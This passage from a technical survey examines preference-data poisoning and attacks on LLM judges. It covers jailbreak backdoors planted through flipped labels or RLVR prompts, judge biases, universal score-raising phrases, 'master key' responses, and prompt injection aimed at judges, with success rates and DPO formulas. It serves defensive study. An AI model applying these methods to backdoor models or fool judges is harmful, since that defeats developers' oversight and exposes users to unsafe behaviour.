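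*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows what an attacker can do with prompts alone when the scoring rule suits the attack. The experiments used reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding problems, where a program checks the final answer. Each poisoned prompt combined a problem with a harmful request and a trigger, in this case a long set of rules with examples. The prompts encouraged the model either to answer both parts or to refuse and stop. A refusal therefore earned nothing, while a harmful reply could earn the full reward if it also solved the problem. The attacker supplied correct reference answers and did not alter the checker.

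About 200 such prompts, roughly 2% of the training data, were enough. After training on mathematics, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 75.7% of test requests containing the trigger, up from 9.0% before training. Its safety score on requests without the trigger was almost the same as after training on clean data alone. Harmful replies became more common as training went on, and the spread of rewards on the poisoned prompts narrowed, as expected when more answers in each group carry the payload.

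The team first tested candidate prompts on other models. It kept those that could produce a harmful reply with a correct solution, and gave priority to those that did so only some of the time. Without the check for successful replies, the attack's success rate on one safety benchmark fell from 64.5% to 32.8%. An attacker who controls only the prompts in a preference dataset could run similar trials with public models and a commercial judge.

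The program in this experiment compared the final answer with a reference and ignored the rest of the reply. A judge model would also read the harmful text and could score the reply lower because of it. When Guo and colleagues compared training methods, backdoors planted through RLHF had the lowest success rates, even though the attacker also poisoned the reward model's training data.

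## How can a planted response win the judge's label?

An attacker who can write a response as well as the prompt doesn't need another model to produce the payload, but still needs the judge to prefer that response. The most honest way is to write the better answer. The attacker can also exploit the judge's biases, add text that raises the score of almost any answer, or address the judge directly.

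### A good answer that carries the payload

A planted response can win the label by correctly answering a question that most models get wrong, while mentioning Pellworth along the way. An accurate judge will usually pick this answer, and so would a careful human, so the label is merited. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) measured how often current judges pick the correct answer. On JudgeBench, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 94.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 93.1%, both with reasoning turned on. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did so 70.1% of the time. At these rates, if 500 planted answers were all correct and their rivals all wrong, the attacker would win 447 more pairs than it lost with Opus as the judge, but only 201 more with Haiku.

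Adding rivals doesn't much reduce a correct response's chance of winning if the rivals are all wrong. On RewardBench 2, where the judge chooses among four answers, Opus picked the right one 88.5% of the time and Haiku 76.2%. It is harder for the attacker to find enough questions that every rival gets wrong. Any recent model can explain the pancakes, so a planted answer to that question would have to win on clarity or depth, where verdicts are harder to predict.

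The payload may also make the answer less attractive to the judge. Under the Bradley–Terry model, advantages and penalties add up in log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Suppose an answer would win 80% of the time without the brand name. Suppose also that adding the name to one of two equally good answers would cut its chances from 50% to 35%. With the name added, the first answer would win about 68% of the time, and the net yield from 500 pairs would fall from 300 to about 180. The real penalty depends on the judge, its instructions and the payload.

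A careful human would reject an otherwise good answer if its payload were false or dangerous. A planted response can therefore deserve the winning label more easily when it carries advertising, an opinion or a habit of style than when it carries harmful advice.

### An answer that suits the judge's habits

Judges have preferences that have little to do with whether an answer is right. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* scored judges on their susceptibility to 12 such biases, where lower scores are better. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 35.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 10.2. On length bias alone, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 66 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 11.

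Newer judges still have some of this weakness. RM-Bench, a test set built around subtle errors and differences in style, includes wrong answers that are more elaborate than the right ones. Subramanian found that the accuracy of GPT-5.6 without reasoning fell by 11.3 percentage points on those pairs. It averaged 88.4% on the whole set, so it would still reject most elaborate wrong answers. The study mainly concerned decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing anything and cost much less to run. Accuracy fell by 12.9 points for Jev, one of the best known, and by 15.0 to 33.1 points for the other 13.

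A bias toward one position is less useful to an attacker, who rarely decides which response the judge reads first. Swapping the two responses changed 38.6% of the JudgeBench verdicts of Kev-4B, a small decision model, and 7.7% to 12.9% of the verdicts of the strongest ones. If the developer shuffles the order, the planted response wins about half of these unstable pairs. With Kev-4B, a wrong answer that lost every stable verdict would therefore still win about 19% of the time. A good planted answer would lose some of its wins for the same reason.

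The attacker can also try formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers in markdown to the same kind of content in plain prose and found that the bias varied with the type of content. A layout that wins on cooking questions might lose on others. With 400 comparisons, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 4 to 5 points. An advantage of 4 points would be easy to miss, but it would give the attacker a net yield of 40 from 500 evenly matched pairs.

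It can be hard to tell whether a label won in this way is mistaken. A careful human might also prefer a longer answer that explains more, but the label is mistaken if the answer won because it repeats itself. *Judging the Judges* used another model to lengthen answers, and it notes that the quality of the added text may have affected the verdicts. It also notes that when judges seem to favor a particular model's writing, that model may simply have written better answers.

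An attacker can automate the search for what raises a judge's score. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues trained a small model to write preambles, instructions that a second model reads before it answers a question. They used the judge's score as the reward and kept the second model's weights fixed, so the small model learned to write preambles that led to high-scoring answers. They built three such pairs of models, all with Command R+ as the judge. The largest pair combined an 8-billion-parameter preamble writer with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

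Alazraki and colleagues tested the preambles on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, against other ways of raising a score, including padding, appeals to authority and the universal phrases described below. The answers written with preambles scored substantially higher. Command R+ was the judge in both training and this test, so the result doesn't show how well the preambles would work on a different judge. The judge receives only an ordinary answer, with no odd phrase or hidden instruction for an inspector to find. Its label is merited if the preamble made the answer better, not just more appealing to the judge.

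### Text that raises almost any answer's score

Some text raises a judge's score regardless of the answer it appears in, and the label is wrong when this makes the worse answer win. The mildest form of such text is persuasive wording. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added it to incorrect solutions in six sets of math problems, and this raised the judges' scores by up to 8% on average. Appeals to consistency had the largest effect. Larger judges were not much more resistant, and judges that compared two answers were also susceptible.

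In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) used a program to search for short phrases that would raise an AI judge's score when added to any text. The program built each phrase one word at a time, adding the word that raised the judge's average score the most. The judge was FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters. The team used two datasets: SummEval, with 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 passages, and TopicalChat, with six possible replies in each of 60 conversations. The program used 20% of the passages and conversations to find the phrases, and the team tested them on the rest.

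The table shows the effect of four-word phrases on FlanT5-xl. In comparisons, the average chance of winning without a phrase is 50%.

| What the judge assessed | Chance of winning a comparison with the phrase | Score from 1 to 5 without the phrase | Score with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 51.3% | 3.73 | 4.74 |
| Summaries, consistency | 57.1% | 3.88 | 4.35 |
| Replies, overall quality | 53.9% | 2.93 | 4.63 |
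| Replies, continuity | 54.1% | 3.02 | 4.32 |

Adding a four-word phrase was enough to put nearly any text in first place when the judge scored each text alone, but phrases found by the same kind of search barely changed the result when it compared two texts. At these rates, 500 planted responses would give the attacker a net yield of 13 to 71 pairs. Raina and colleagues suggest that when a judge scores one text, the phrase can turn that text into an unfamiliar kind of input that happens to get high scores. In a comparison, the phrase has to work against every possible rival text, which is harder.

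The team then tested the phrases on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, but only for scoring single texts, so the study provides no evidence that a phrase found on one judge would win comparisons on another. In single-text scoring, the phrases for replies carried over well, especially for continuity, while those for summaries had mixed success. Phrases aimed at overall quality worked less well on the more powerful judges.

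Even a response with no content can pass a yes-or-no check. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that introduce a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5 72B, kept rewarding it. The team then tested judges with ten of these contentless responses, which they called "master keys", including a blank space, punctuation marks and generic opening phrases. Each judge had the question and a correct reference answer, and had to decide whether the response matched it.

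| Judge | Average rate of false acceptance | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

For GPT-4o, a blank space worked up to about 36% of the time, and an opening phrase produced the highest rate in the table. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average success rate for Qwen2.5 72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5 7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

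Zhao and colleagues trained Master-RM to resist the master keys. They cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentence, labeled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. Master-RM rejected nearly all the master keys, although none appeared among the added fragments, and it still agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

Li, Wu and Liu found in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) that searching for such text by machine made it more effective. They drew short, natural-looking pieces of text from the judge's own predictions of what might come next. They tested six judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in 24 combinations of judge and dataset. In 22 of those combinations, the false acceptance rate, pooled over the pieces of text, exceeded 90%.

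These results don't apply directly to preference labels, because the judges saw no rival response. If a pipeline checked each answer separately, a falsely accepted answer would tie with a correct rival and beat only a rejected one. A punctuation mark alone also can't carry a payload, so the attacker would have to attach the master key to an answer that does. Zhao and colleagues tested the keys only as complete responses.

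### Writing to the judge

The least honest method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides text in the material being judged and the judge treats it as part of its instructions. A label won this way is wrong unless the response deserved to win anyway.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested an extreme case, a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant response to every question. They entered it in AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 questions and compares each response with one from GPT-4. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was also the judge. Responses that contained only self-praise or voting instructions won less than 1% of the time. A response that imitated the layout of the judge's input, so that the judge evaluated a fake comparison instead of the real one, did far better, whether it was placed first or second.

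This response had a 76.8% win rate after AlpacaEval's adjustment for length, and 86.5% with a prefix found by random search. The adjustment is meant to stop long answers from having an unfair advantage, so it favors a short response like this one. Labeling runs normally don't adjust for length. With the prefix, the unadjusted win rate was 76.9%, or 84.0% if each verdict counts as either a win or a loss. The 84.0% figure is the closest of these to a win probability.

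Zheng and colleagues tuned the prefix on prompts from UltraFeedback and never used the benchmark questions, so the attack carried over to new questions. It depended more on the judge's template. The team knew each benchmark's public template and wrote a separate version of the response for each one. An attacker who doesn't know how a developer formats the judge's input would have to guess what to imitate.

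The JudgeDeceiver attack, from *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), needs even more knowledge of the judge. The attacker picks a question and a poor answer, then uses another model to generate some likely rival answers. A program repeatedly changes the words of a short sequence attached to the poor answer to make the judge more likely to choose that answer. It selects the changes using the judge's internal gradients, which show how each change would affect the verdict. The program tries the answer in every position and favors sequences that read more naturally.

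The first version of the paper tested this on 20 questions with two open judges, OpenChat 3.5 and Mistral 7B. The judges compared each planted answer with 50 others from ten models that the program had not trained against. Without the added text, the judges chose the better answer between 85.7% and 99.5% of the time. With it, they chose the planted answer between 88.0% and 93.2% of the time. A hand-written sentence praising the answer worked only about 10% of the time on OpenChat and 20% on Mistral.

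In that version, the team tested the sequences only on the judge it had attacked, and described RLAIF only as a possible use. In the final version, Shi and colleagues report that the attack worked in a case study of RLAIF. These results show that a fixed, known open judge from that period was easy to control, but an attacker can't compute gradients for a commercial judge.

The judges tested in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) varied widely in how they responded to simpler injections. The paper inserted instructions into research papers that AI reviewers had originally scored low. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model, scores rose for 96.4% of the papers from one conference but only 25.8% of those from another. With the newer Gemini 3 Flash, repeating the instruction did not reliably help, but its location and especially its wording made a large difference. The judges scored one paper at a time, the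 format in which Raina and colleagues found judges easier to fool.

Subramanian tested comparisons, using JudgeBench and LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer follows the instructions and the other may only appear to. The test added a note to the evaluator to each wrong answer and counted how many of the judge's correct verdicts reversed. A wrong answer can also win without the note, so its win probability is roughly:

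q = (1 − accuracy) + accuracy × share of correct verdicts reversed

This assumes that the note never makes a judge reject a wrong answer it would otherwise have chosen. The accuracy figures below weight the two benchmarks by size.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts reversed | Approximate win probability | Net yield from 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 93% | 0.4% | 0.07 | 430 against the attacker |
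| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 91% | 1.1% | 0.10 | 400 against the attacker |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 86% | 2.3% | 0.16 | 340 against the attacker |
| Haiku 5.5 | 72% | 2.3% | 0.29 | 210 against the attacker |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 85% | 23.3% | 0.35 | 150 against the attacker |
| Mercury-Decide (decision model) | 84% | 49.0% | 0.57 | 70 for the attacker |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 67% | 77.3% | 0.85 | 350 for the attacker |

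Adding a note to a wrong answer is a bad strategy against the strongest judges, and nearly all the wins against them in the table come from their ordinary errors. The small Qwen model, however, would label most of the planted answers as chosen. Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't reliably predict this weakness. Mercury-Decide is about as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but it reversed about 20 times as large a share of its correct verdicts. Another decision model, DReX-Max, reversed none of its correct verdicts.

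Subramanian designed the notes, and the results don't cover text optimized against each judge, so a determined attacker might do better. The test also provides little evidence about adding a note to a good answer. The note might help the answer win some close comparisons, or it might count against an answer that would have won without it.

### What success rates mean for a labeling run

The scoring format can matter as much as the choice of judge. If a pipeline scores each response alone and marks the higher-scoring one as chosen, a response that a planted phrase lifts from 2.93 to 4.63 would beat almost any average rival. The same judge might give that response only a 54% chance of winning a direct comparison. UltraFeedback falls between these formats, because GPT-4 read all four answers in one input but scored each separately. Raina and colleagues did not test that format, so neither of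 their results shows how likely a planted response is to win under it. Scores can also tie at the top of the scale, and the developer's rule for ties then determines the label.

Judging every pair in both orders and keeping only the consistent verdicts need not reduce the planted answers' net yield, meaning the labels they win minus the labels they lose. On one set of questions, JudgeDeceiver's planted answers won 90.8% of Mistral's verdicts, averaged over both orders, and won 83.4% of the pairs in both orders. These figures imply that the order decided about 14.8% of the pairs and that the planted answer lost both ways in about 1.8%. If the developer keeps only the pairs with consistent verdicts, the net yield per 100 original pairs is 83.4 − 1.8 = 81.6. If the developer instead judges each pair once, in a random order, it is 90.8 − 9.2, which is also 81.6.

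The two results are always equal because, when the order is random, an order-dependent pair is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt them. Checking both orders removes noise from the dataset, but it reduces the attacker's net yield only if the planted response would otherwise have appeared more often in the favored position. It also exposes attacks that work from only one position. On the LLMBar questions, the hand-written sentence won 18.8% of Mistral's verdicts on average, but it won in both orders for only 0.2% of the pairs.

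An attack's success rate on one judge may also be a poor guide to its success on another. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* tried 15 attacks on 10 judges and found no model family that resisted all of them. If a developer picks a judge at random for each pair, the attacker's win probability is the average over the judges. If Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.5-4B were equally likely to be picked, the note on a wrong answer would win about 46% of the time, and out of 500 pairs the attacker would lose 40 more than they won. A vote among several judges would give a different result, depending on how often the same text fools them together.

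The attacker usually doesn't know the rival responses either, or how many there will be. Shi and colleagues tested this on one question with Mistral. A sequence optimized for comparisons among four responses won at least 98% of the time when the judge compared two, three or four, but 79% when it compared five. Optimizing for five raised the rate to at least 99% but took more computation. The rivals in these tests came from models such as Llama 2, Claude 2 and GPT-4. Current models write better answers, which may make the judge more likely to reject a poor one.

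## What does an attacker lose by not being able to flip labels?

An annotator who sets the labels doesn't need to influence a judge's choice. Rando and Tramèr used this control over labels to plant a jailbreak backdoor, whose trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests. Most earlier backdoors in language models had a narrow aim, such as producing negative text about one named target, but this one had to work on any request.

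### A jailbreak backdoor planted with false labels

The attacker is an annotator on a harmlessness project. They write a harmful request, add the trigger at the end, read two answers from a model without safety training, and mark the more harmful answer as better. The reward model should learn to prefer harmful answers when a prompt contains the trigger, and reinforcement learning should then train the policy to write them.

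Collecting new annotations would have cost too much, so the team simulated the attack on the harmlessness part of a public Anthropic dataset, about 42,500 comparisons. They picked a random share of these, added the trigger to each prompt, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained Llama 2 reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model gave the safer of two test answers the higher score.

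| Share of pairs poisoned | Pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

212 poisoned pairs were enough to push the reward model's accuracy below 50% on prompts with the trigger, meaning it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall, so a developer who tested it without the trigger would notice nothing. Six other triggers, including a single symbol, gave similar results.

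The backdoor was much harder to get into the policy. The team trained policies with reinforcement learning and gave them 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. A clean reward model scored the answers without seeing the trigger. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the pairs, and it was stronger at 10%. At 3%, a weaker backdoor appeared only after a second pass of reinforcement learning or when the poisoned prompts were all about murder. The murder backdoor spread little to other topics.

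The policy is harder to poison than the reward model because it has to write harmful answers before the reward model can reward them, and the attacker controls neither the answers nor the scores. Extra poisoned pairs help by making the reward model more confident and by putting more triggered prompts into the reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr suspect that this kind of training tolerates false labels well because human annotators disagree so often. They think an attacker might not manage to poison 5% of the data in practice.

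Reinforcement learning did help the attacker in one respect, since the backdoor did not carry over to new prompts and topics when the team only fine-tuned models on the poisoned answers.

### Both responses share the trigger

This attack needs false labels because the trigger is in the prompt, which both responses share. If t is the trigger and the judge ignores it, then in the notation for verdicts used earlier:

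J(x + t, y1, y2 | R) = J(x, y1, y2 | R)

If y1 is a refusal and y2 gives harmful instructions, a judge with ordinary harmlessness instructions picks the refusal with or without the trigger. The pair then trains the policy to refuse when the trigger is present, the opposite of what the attacker wants. If a judge had labeled the 2,127 pairs from the 5% experiment and picked the harmful answer 5% of the time, about 106 pairs would have trained the policy toward the backdoor and about 2,021 away from it.

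Rando and Tramèr mention in passing that a developer could make the pipeline more robust by having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers. A pipeline with an AI judge already separates these roles.

The attacker could try to fool the judge on only the triggered prompts, using the methods in the previous section, but the text that fools the judge also ends up in the training data. If the deceptive text is in the harmful response, the policy learns to write it along with the harmful content. If it is in the prompt, it becomes part of the trigger, and the attacker has to type it every time they use the backdoor. The attacker may accept this, since Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor whose trigger was a long set of rules.

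A backdoor can also form without any false labels if a good answer can contain the payload. Suppose the attacker recommends Pellworth pans only in answers about pancakes. The judge may pick those answers on their merits, whatever the topic. But if no other pairs mention Pellworth, the policy can still learn to connect the brand with pancakes, because the attacker chose where the brand appears. A clean-label attacker has less control than a label flipper over whether the policy also recommends Pellworth on other topics. A label flipper could add Pellworth answers on those topics and mark them as rejected, while a clean-label attacker would have to get the judge to reject them.

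The argument about shared triggers also assumes that the judge and the policy take in the same prompt. Jian and Yang get around this by altering the image in a prompt so slightly that a person doesn't notice, and the correct answer stays correct. They choose the alterations by gradient alignment, so that training on the altered pair should push the model in the direction the attacker wants. They prove that this reverses the model's preference under a certain condition. In tests on four models and three attack tasks, a small number of altered pairs gave high success rates and left normal behavior intact. The labels in these pairs are valid, so a poisoned prompt doesn't always need a false label. Text is harder to change without a reader noticing.

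### Which payloads can a good answer carry?

How much an attacker loses by not being able to flip labels depends largely on the payload. No published experiment appears to have compared how judges treat the five payloads below, so the table's entries are inferences from the results in earlier sections.

| Payload | Would a careful reader choose the planted answer? | What the attacker needs from the judge |
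|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | No | A wrong verdict on most triggered prompts |
| Insecure code | Only if they miss the flaw | To overlook the flaw and credit the rest of the code |
| False fact that nobody can easily check | Perhaps, if the answer is better in other ways | To let the claim pass |
| Brand mention | Often, if the answer is better in other ways | To penalize the advertising only slightly |
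| Style, such as longer answers | Often | An ordinary verdict, or a bias toward that style |

Style is the easiest target for an attacker who can't flip labels. Some AI judges already favor longer answers, as Olmo 3's did, so an attacker who wants a model to give longer answers might need to do little more than write long, competent ones.

The effect of false facts on the judge's choice varies more. The Olmo 3 pairs discussed earlier suggest that an answer will usually lose if the judge can recognize its claim as false, but that a false claim the judge can't check does little to hurt the answer's chances.

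Insecure code falls between these cases. Code that skips a security check, like the payload in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, can run correctly and do what the user asked. A judge told to look for security flaws would probably notice the missing check, but one assessing general helpfulness might not. If the judge misses the flaw, its label is mistaken, because a careful human would have checked for it.

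A model may still fail to learn a payload that fits easily into a good answer, such as an opinion. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used poisoned pairs to try to train models to express a negative opinion of AI whenever a prompt concerned AI. With 10% of the pairs poisoned and one pass of DPO, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The paper suggests that DPO may partly explain these low rates, because it raises the chosen answer's probability only relative to the rejected answer's, which doesn't directly make the chosen answer likely.

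### What one label is worth in DPO

For DPO, the value of a label has an exact formula. Take one planted pair and let b be the difference between two gradients:

b = ∇ log π(planted | x) − ∇ log π(rival | x)

Each gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's internal weights to make that response more likely as fast as possible. Moving along b therefore favors the planted response over its rival. Let m be the margin from the attacker's side, so that it grows as the policy moves toward the planted response. The pair's contribution to the training update depends on the label:

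planted response chosen: +β σ(−βm) b

rival chosen: −β σ(βm) b

Flipping a label shifts the update by exactly βb, because σ(−βm) and σ(βm) add up to 1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove this for any differentiable policy in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. An attacker who can't flip labels loses this shift on every pair that the judge decides against them, and nothing on the rest.

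The next table gives the contributions in units of βb. The last column is the average over wins and losses for a planted response that wins with probability 0.8, and equals 0.8 − σ(βm).

| βm | Planted response wins | Planted response loses | Effect of flipping the label | Average at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | +0.50 | −0.50 | 1 | +0.30 |
| 1 | +0.27 | −0.73 | 1 | +0.07 |
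| 2 | +0.12 | −0.88 | 1 | −0.08 |

At the start of training, adding a new pair has half the effect of flipping an existing one, even if the planted response is certain to win. The gap widens as the policy learns that response, because the added pair's effect shrinks while the flip's stays the same. The flipped pair itself has no more influence than an added pair with the same text and label, but flipping also removes an honest pair, whose opposing effect would have grown as the policy learned the planted response.

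At the start of training, 150 flips have the same effect as 500 planted pairs with a win probability of 0.8 if b is the same for all of them. In practice, b differs from pair to pair and changes as the policy changes. An attacker who writes responses has an advantage over one who flips labels because they can choose b.

A label flipper can only use responses already in the dataset. If none of them mentions the brand Pellworth, flipping labels can't directly teach the policy to recommend it. Olmo 3's pairs, for example, contained almost no brand recommendations. An attacker who writes responses can add mentions of Pellworth.

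The response author also faces a tradeoff. If the two answers are the same except for a sentence about Pellworth, nearly all of b concerns that sentence, but the judge has no other reason to choose the planted answer. Making the planted answer much clearer than its rival will help it win more often, but the pair will then mostly teach the policy to write clearly.

### Flipping fewer labels

Rando and Tramèr poisoned random pairs in most of their tests, but later attackers selected which pairs to poison. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, tried to make a model write longer answers, which cost more when a service charges by length. Their method, RankPoison, starts with pairs in which the rejected answer is longer. It keeps the pairs whose two answers get almost equal scores from a clean reward model, then flips the labels on those with the largest difference in length.

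The team flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in a public dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with reinforcement learning. Its answers were longer than a clean model's on 73.1% of prompts, compared with 57.1% when the team flipped labels at random among pairs with a longer rejected answer. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, while random flipping raised it to 13.7%. In a backdoor version, the trigger was a question that began with "How". The model gave longer answers to 70.2% of those questions and to 54.4% of other prompts.

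A clean-label attacker could use part of this method by looking for questions where a reward model scores two answers almost equally. A judge may also find those answers close, so a small advantage could decide the label.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) took the opposite approach and flipped the pairs with the largest margin between the chosen and rejected answers, as measured by a policy trained on clean data. They used the same Anthropic data and a similar jailbreak backdoor, but trained with DPO. Flipping the top 0.5% of pairs worked about as well as flipping 4% to 5% at random.

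That result took several passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Flipping a chosen 0.5% of the pairs gave a rating of 2.09 after two passes and 3.42 after five, while flipping the same number at random gave 1.99 and 2.26. The best pairs to flip also differed between models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top 0.5%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train would lose some of the benefit of choosing pairs.

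An attacker who can't flip labels directly can't copy this method, because the most valuable pairs to flip are those in which the safe answer is most clearly better, and a judge is least likely to mislabel those.

Without a trigger, flipping was far less efficient. To make Mistral 7B harmful in general, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the labels even when they chose the pairs by margin, and about 50% when they chose them at random. They conclude that developers should protect their prompts from tampering, because a small attack needs the trigger to work. In AI-labeled data, the prompt is also the part that outsiders can reach most easily, but they would have to plant the trigger without flipping labels.

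Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, repeated the jailbreak attack on newer models, with an ordinary sentence as the trigger. On Qwen3 1.7B, flipping the labels on a random 1.5% of the DPO pairs gave the attack a 92.8% success rate, and flipping 2% gave 100%. Flipping even 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect on Qwen3 1.7B after reinforcement learning. This doesn't contradict Rando and Tramèr's result, because Qwen3 1.7B was unusually resistant; it was the only one of the four models on which the attack had little effect when the team also poisoned the earlier fine-tuning stage.

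Fine-tuning examples have no preference label, so an attacker who can add some doesn't need a judge's approval. Sanderson and colleagues replaced refusals with harmful answers in 2% of the refusal examples, and the backdoor then worked more than 90% of the time. But DPO on unflipped labels reduced the success rate to nearly zero, and the backdoor survived only when the attacker also flipped preference labels. On Qwen3 1.7B, about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples and flipped labels on 1% of preference pairs were enough for a 100% success rate. With an honest judge, the attacker couldn't flip those labels, and any triggered prompts the judge labeled correctly would train the model to refuse.

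### How few flips could be enough?

Two papers from 2026 treat the number of flips as a mathematical problem. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* starts from an existing attack and looks for one that produces the same result with fewer flips. This is possible because a simple reward model scores each answer by adding up a fixed number of features. If the dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features, different sets of labels will produce the same reward model. Finding the set that requires the fewest flips is a convex optimization problem, which standard software solves reliably.

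The team applied this to RankPoison, starting from flips of 5% of the labels. On an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the attack needed 20% to 30% fewer flips, or between 5,600 and 6,400 instead of about 8,000. On a dataset of 73,907 comparisons, it needed 8% to 13% fewer. The team found no reduction on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which had more features than comparisons.

The attacks that flipped fewer labels were sometimes weaker. On the largest dataset, the original attack made Llama 2 13B's answers 163% longer, and the version with fewer flips made them 127% longer. The theory assumes that the attacker knows how the reward model represents answers and can set the probability of each label exactly, but the real attack has to round these probabilities to whole labels.

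Yang and colleagues study DPO with a log-linear policy, a simplified model that scores each response by adding up fixed features. In this model, b never changes during training, so every possible flip adds a fixed vector to the update. The attacker must find a small set of flips whose vectors add up to the shift that leads to the target policy. Finding an exact solution is hard for large datasets, and the paper offers two approximate methods.

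In one test, the team built a problem that could be solved by flipping seven labels among 50 real comparisons, and both methods found all seven. By the paper's measure of distance between policies, the resulting policy was 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on clean labels. Because the team planted the solution, the test shows how well the search works but not how many flips a real goal would take.

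The same approach gives a minimum number of flips. If g is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, an attacker needs at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips to reach that policy exactly, because each flip can shift the update by at most 2β. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models were easier to poison when β was small. That may still fit this bound, even though a smaller β makes each flip weaker, because it also weakens the honest pairs, so g can shrink too, and it lets the policy move further from where it started.

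*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who writes and adds new pairs, and also labels them. It assumes that this attacker can write a response with any combination of features, and so can choose b freely. Even then, the number of pairs the attacker must add depends on the size of the existing dataset, because the honest data counteracts them. According to Yang and colleagues, this number grows in proportion to the dataset's size. The attacker would need still more pairs if a judge rejected some of the planted ones.

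### Label flipping and clean-label poisoning compared

The table compares two attackers. The first only flips labels, except where the table notes that they also add a trigger to prompts. The second writes prompts or responses for an AI judge to label. The figures for label flipping come from experiments. Those for clean-label poisoning are derived from the win probability q and apply when the developer keeps the losing pairs.

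| | Label flipping | Clean-label poisoning through a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The labels, and also the prompts for a planted trigger | Prompts, responses or both, but no labels |
| Goals within reach | Anything that existing responses already show, including harmful answers and greater length | Payloads that a good answer can carry, such as a brand, a style or a claim that is hard to check |
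| Goals mostly out of reach | New content that no response in the dataset contains | Jailbreaks and plainly false claims, unless the judge is easy to fool |
| Cost | For a jailbreak backdoor, about 0.5% of pairs with DPO and well-chosen flips, 1.5% to 5% with random flips in DPO, and 5% with reinforcement learning | At the start of DPO, 2/(2q − 1) planted pairs for each flip with the same b. No number is enough if q is 0.5 or less |
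| Traces in the labels | Labels that the judge or a careful reader would often reverse, except on close pairs | Labels that the judge would usually assign again. A careful reader would confirm the merited ones |
| Traces in the text | None, apart from any trigger | The payload, repeated across many pairs, and any text meant to fool the judge |

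## What carries over from clean-label attacks on image classifiers?

Researchers tested clean-label attacks on image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes such as "frog" or "airplane", before AI judges came into use for preference data. An attacker who can't change the labels has to make the classifier learn something false from correctly labeled pictures. The attacker can alter a picture of one thing so that the classifier's internal representation of it matches that of something else, or add a trigger and make it the easiest clue to the label.

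### Feature collision

An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer draws boundaries between the classes in this feature space. Shafahi and colleagues rely on the fact that two pictures can look nothing alike to a person and still have almost the same features.

Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to label one particular photo of an airplane, the target, as a frog. The attacker starts from an ordinary picture of a frog, the base, and looks for a poisoned picture p that makes this sum as small as possible:

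‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + c ‖p − b‖²

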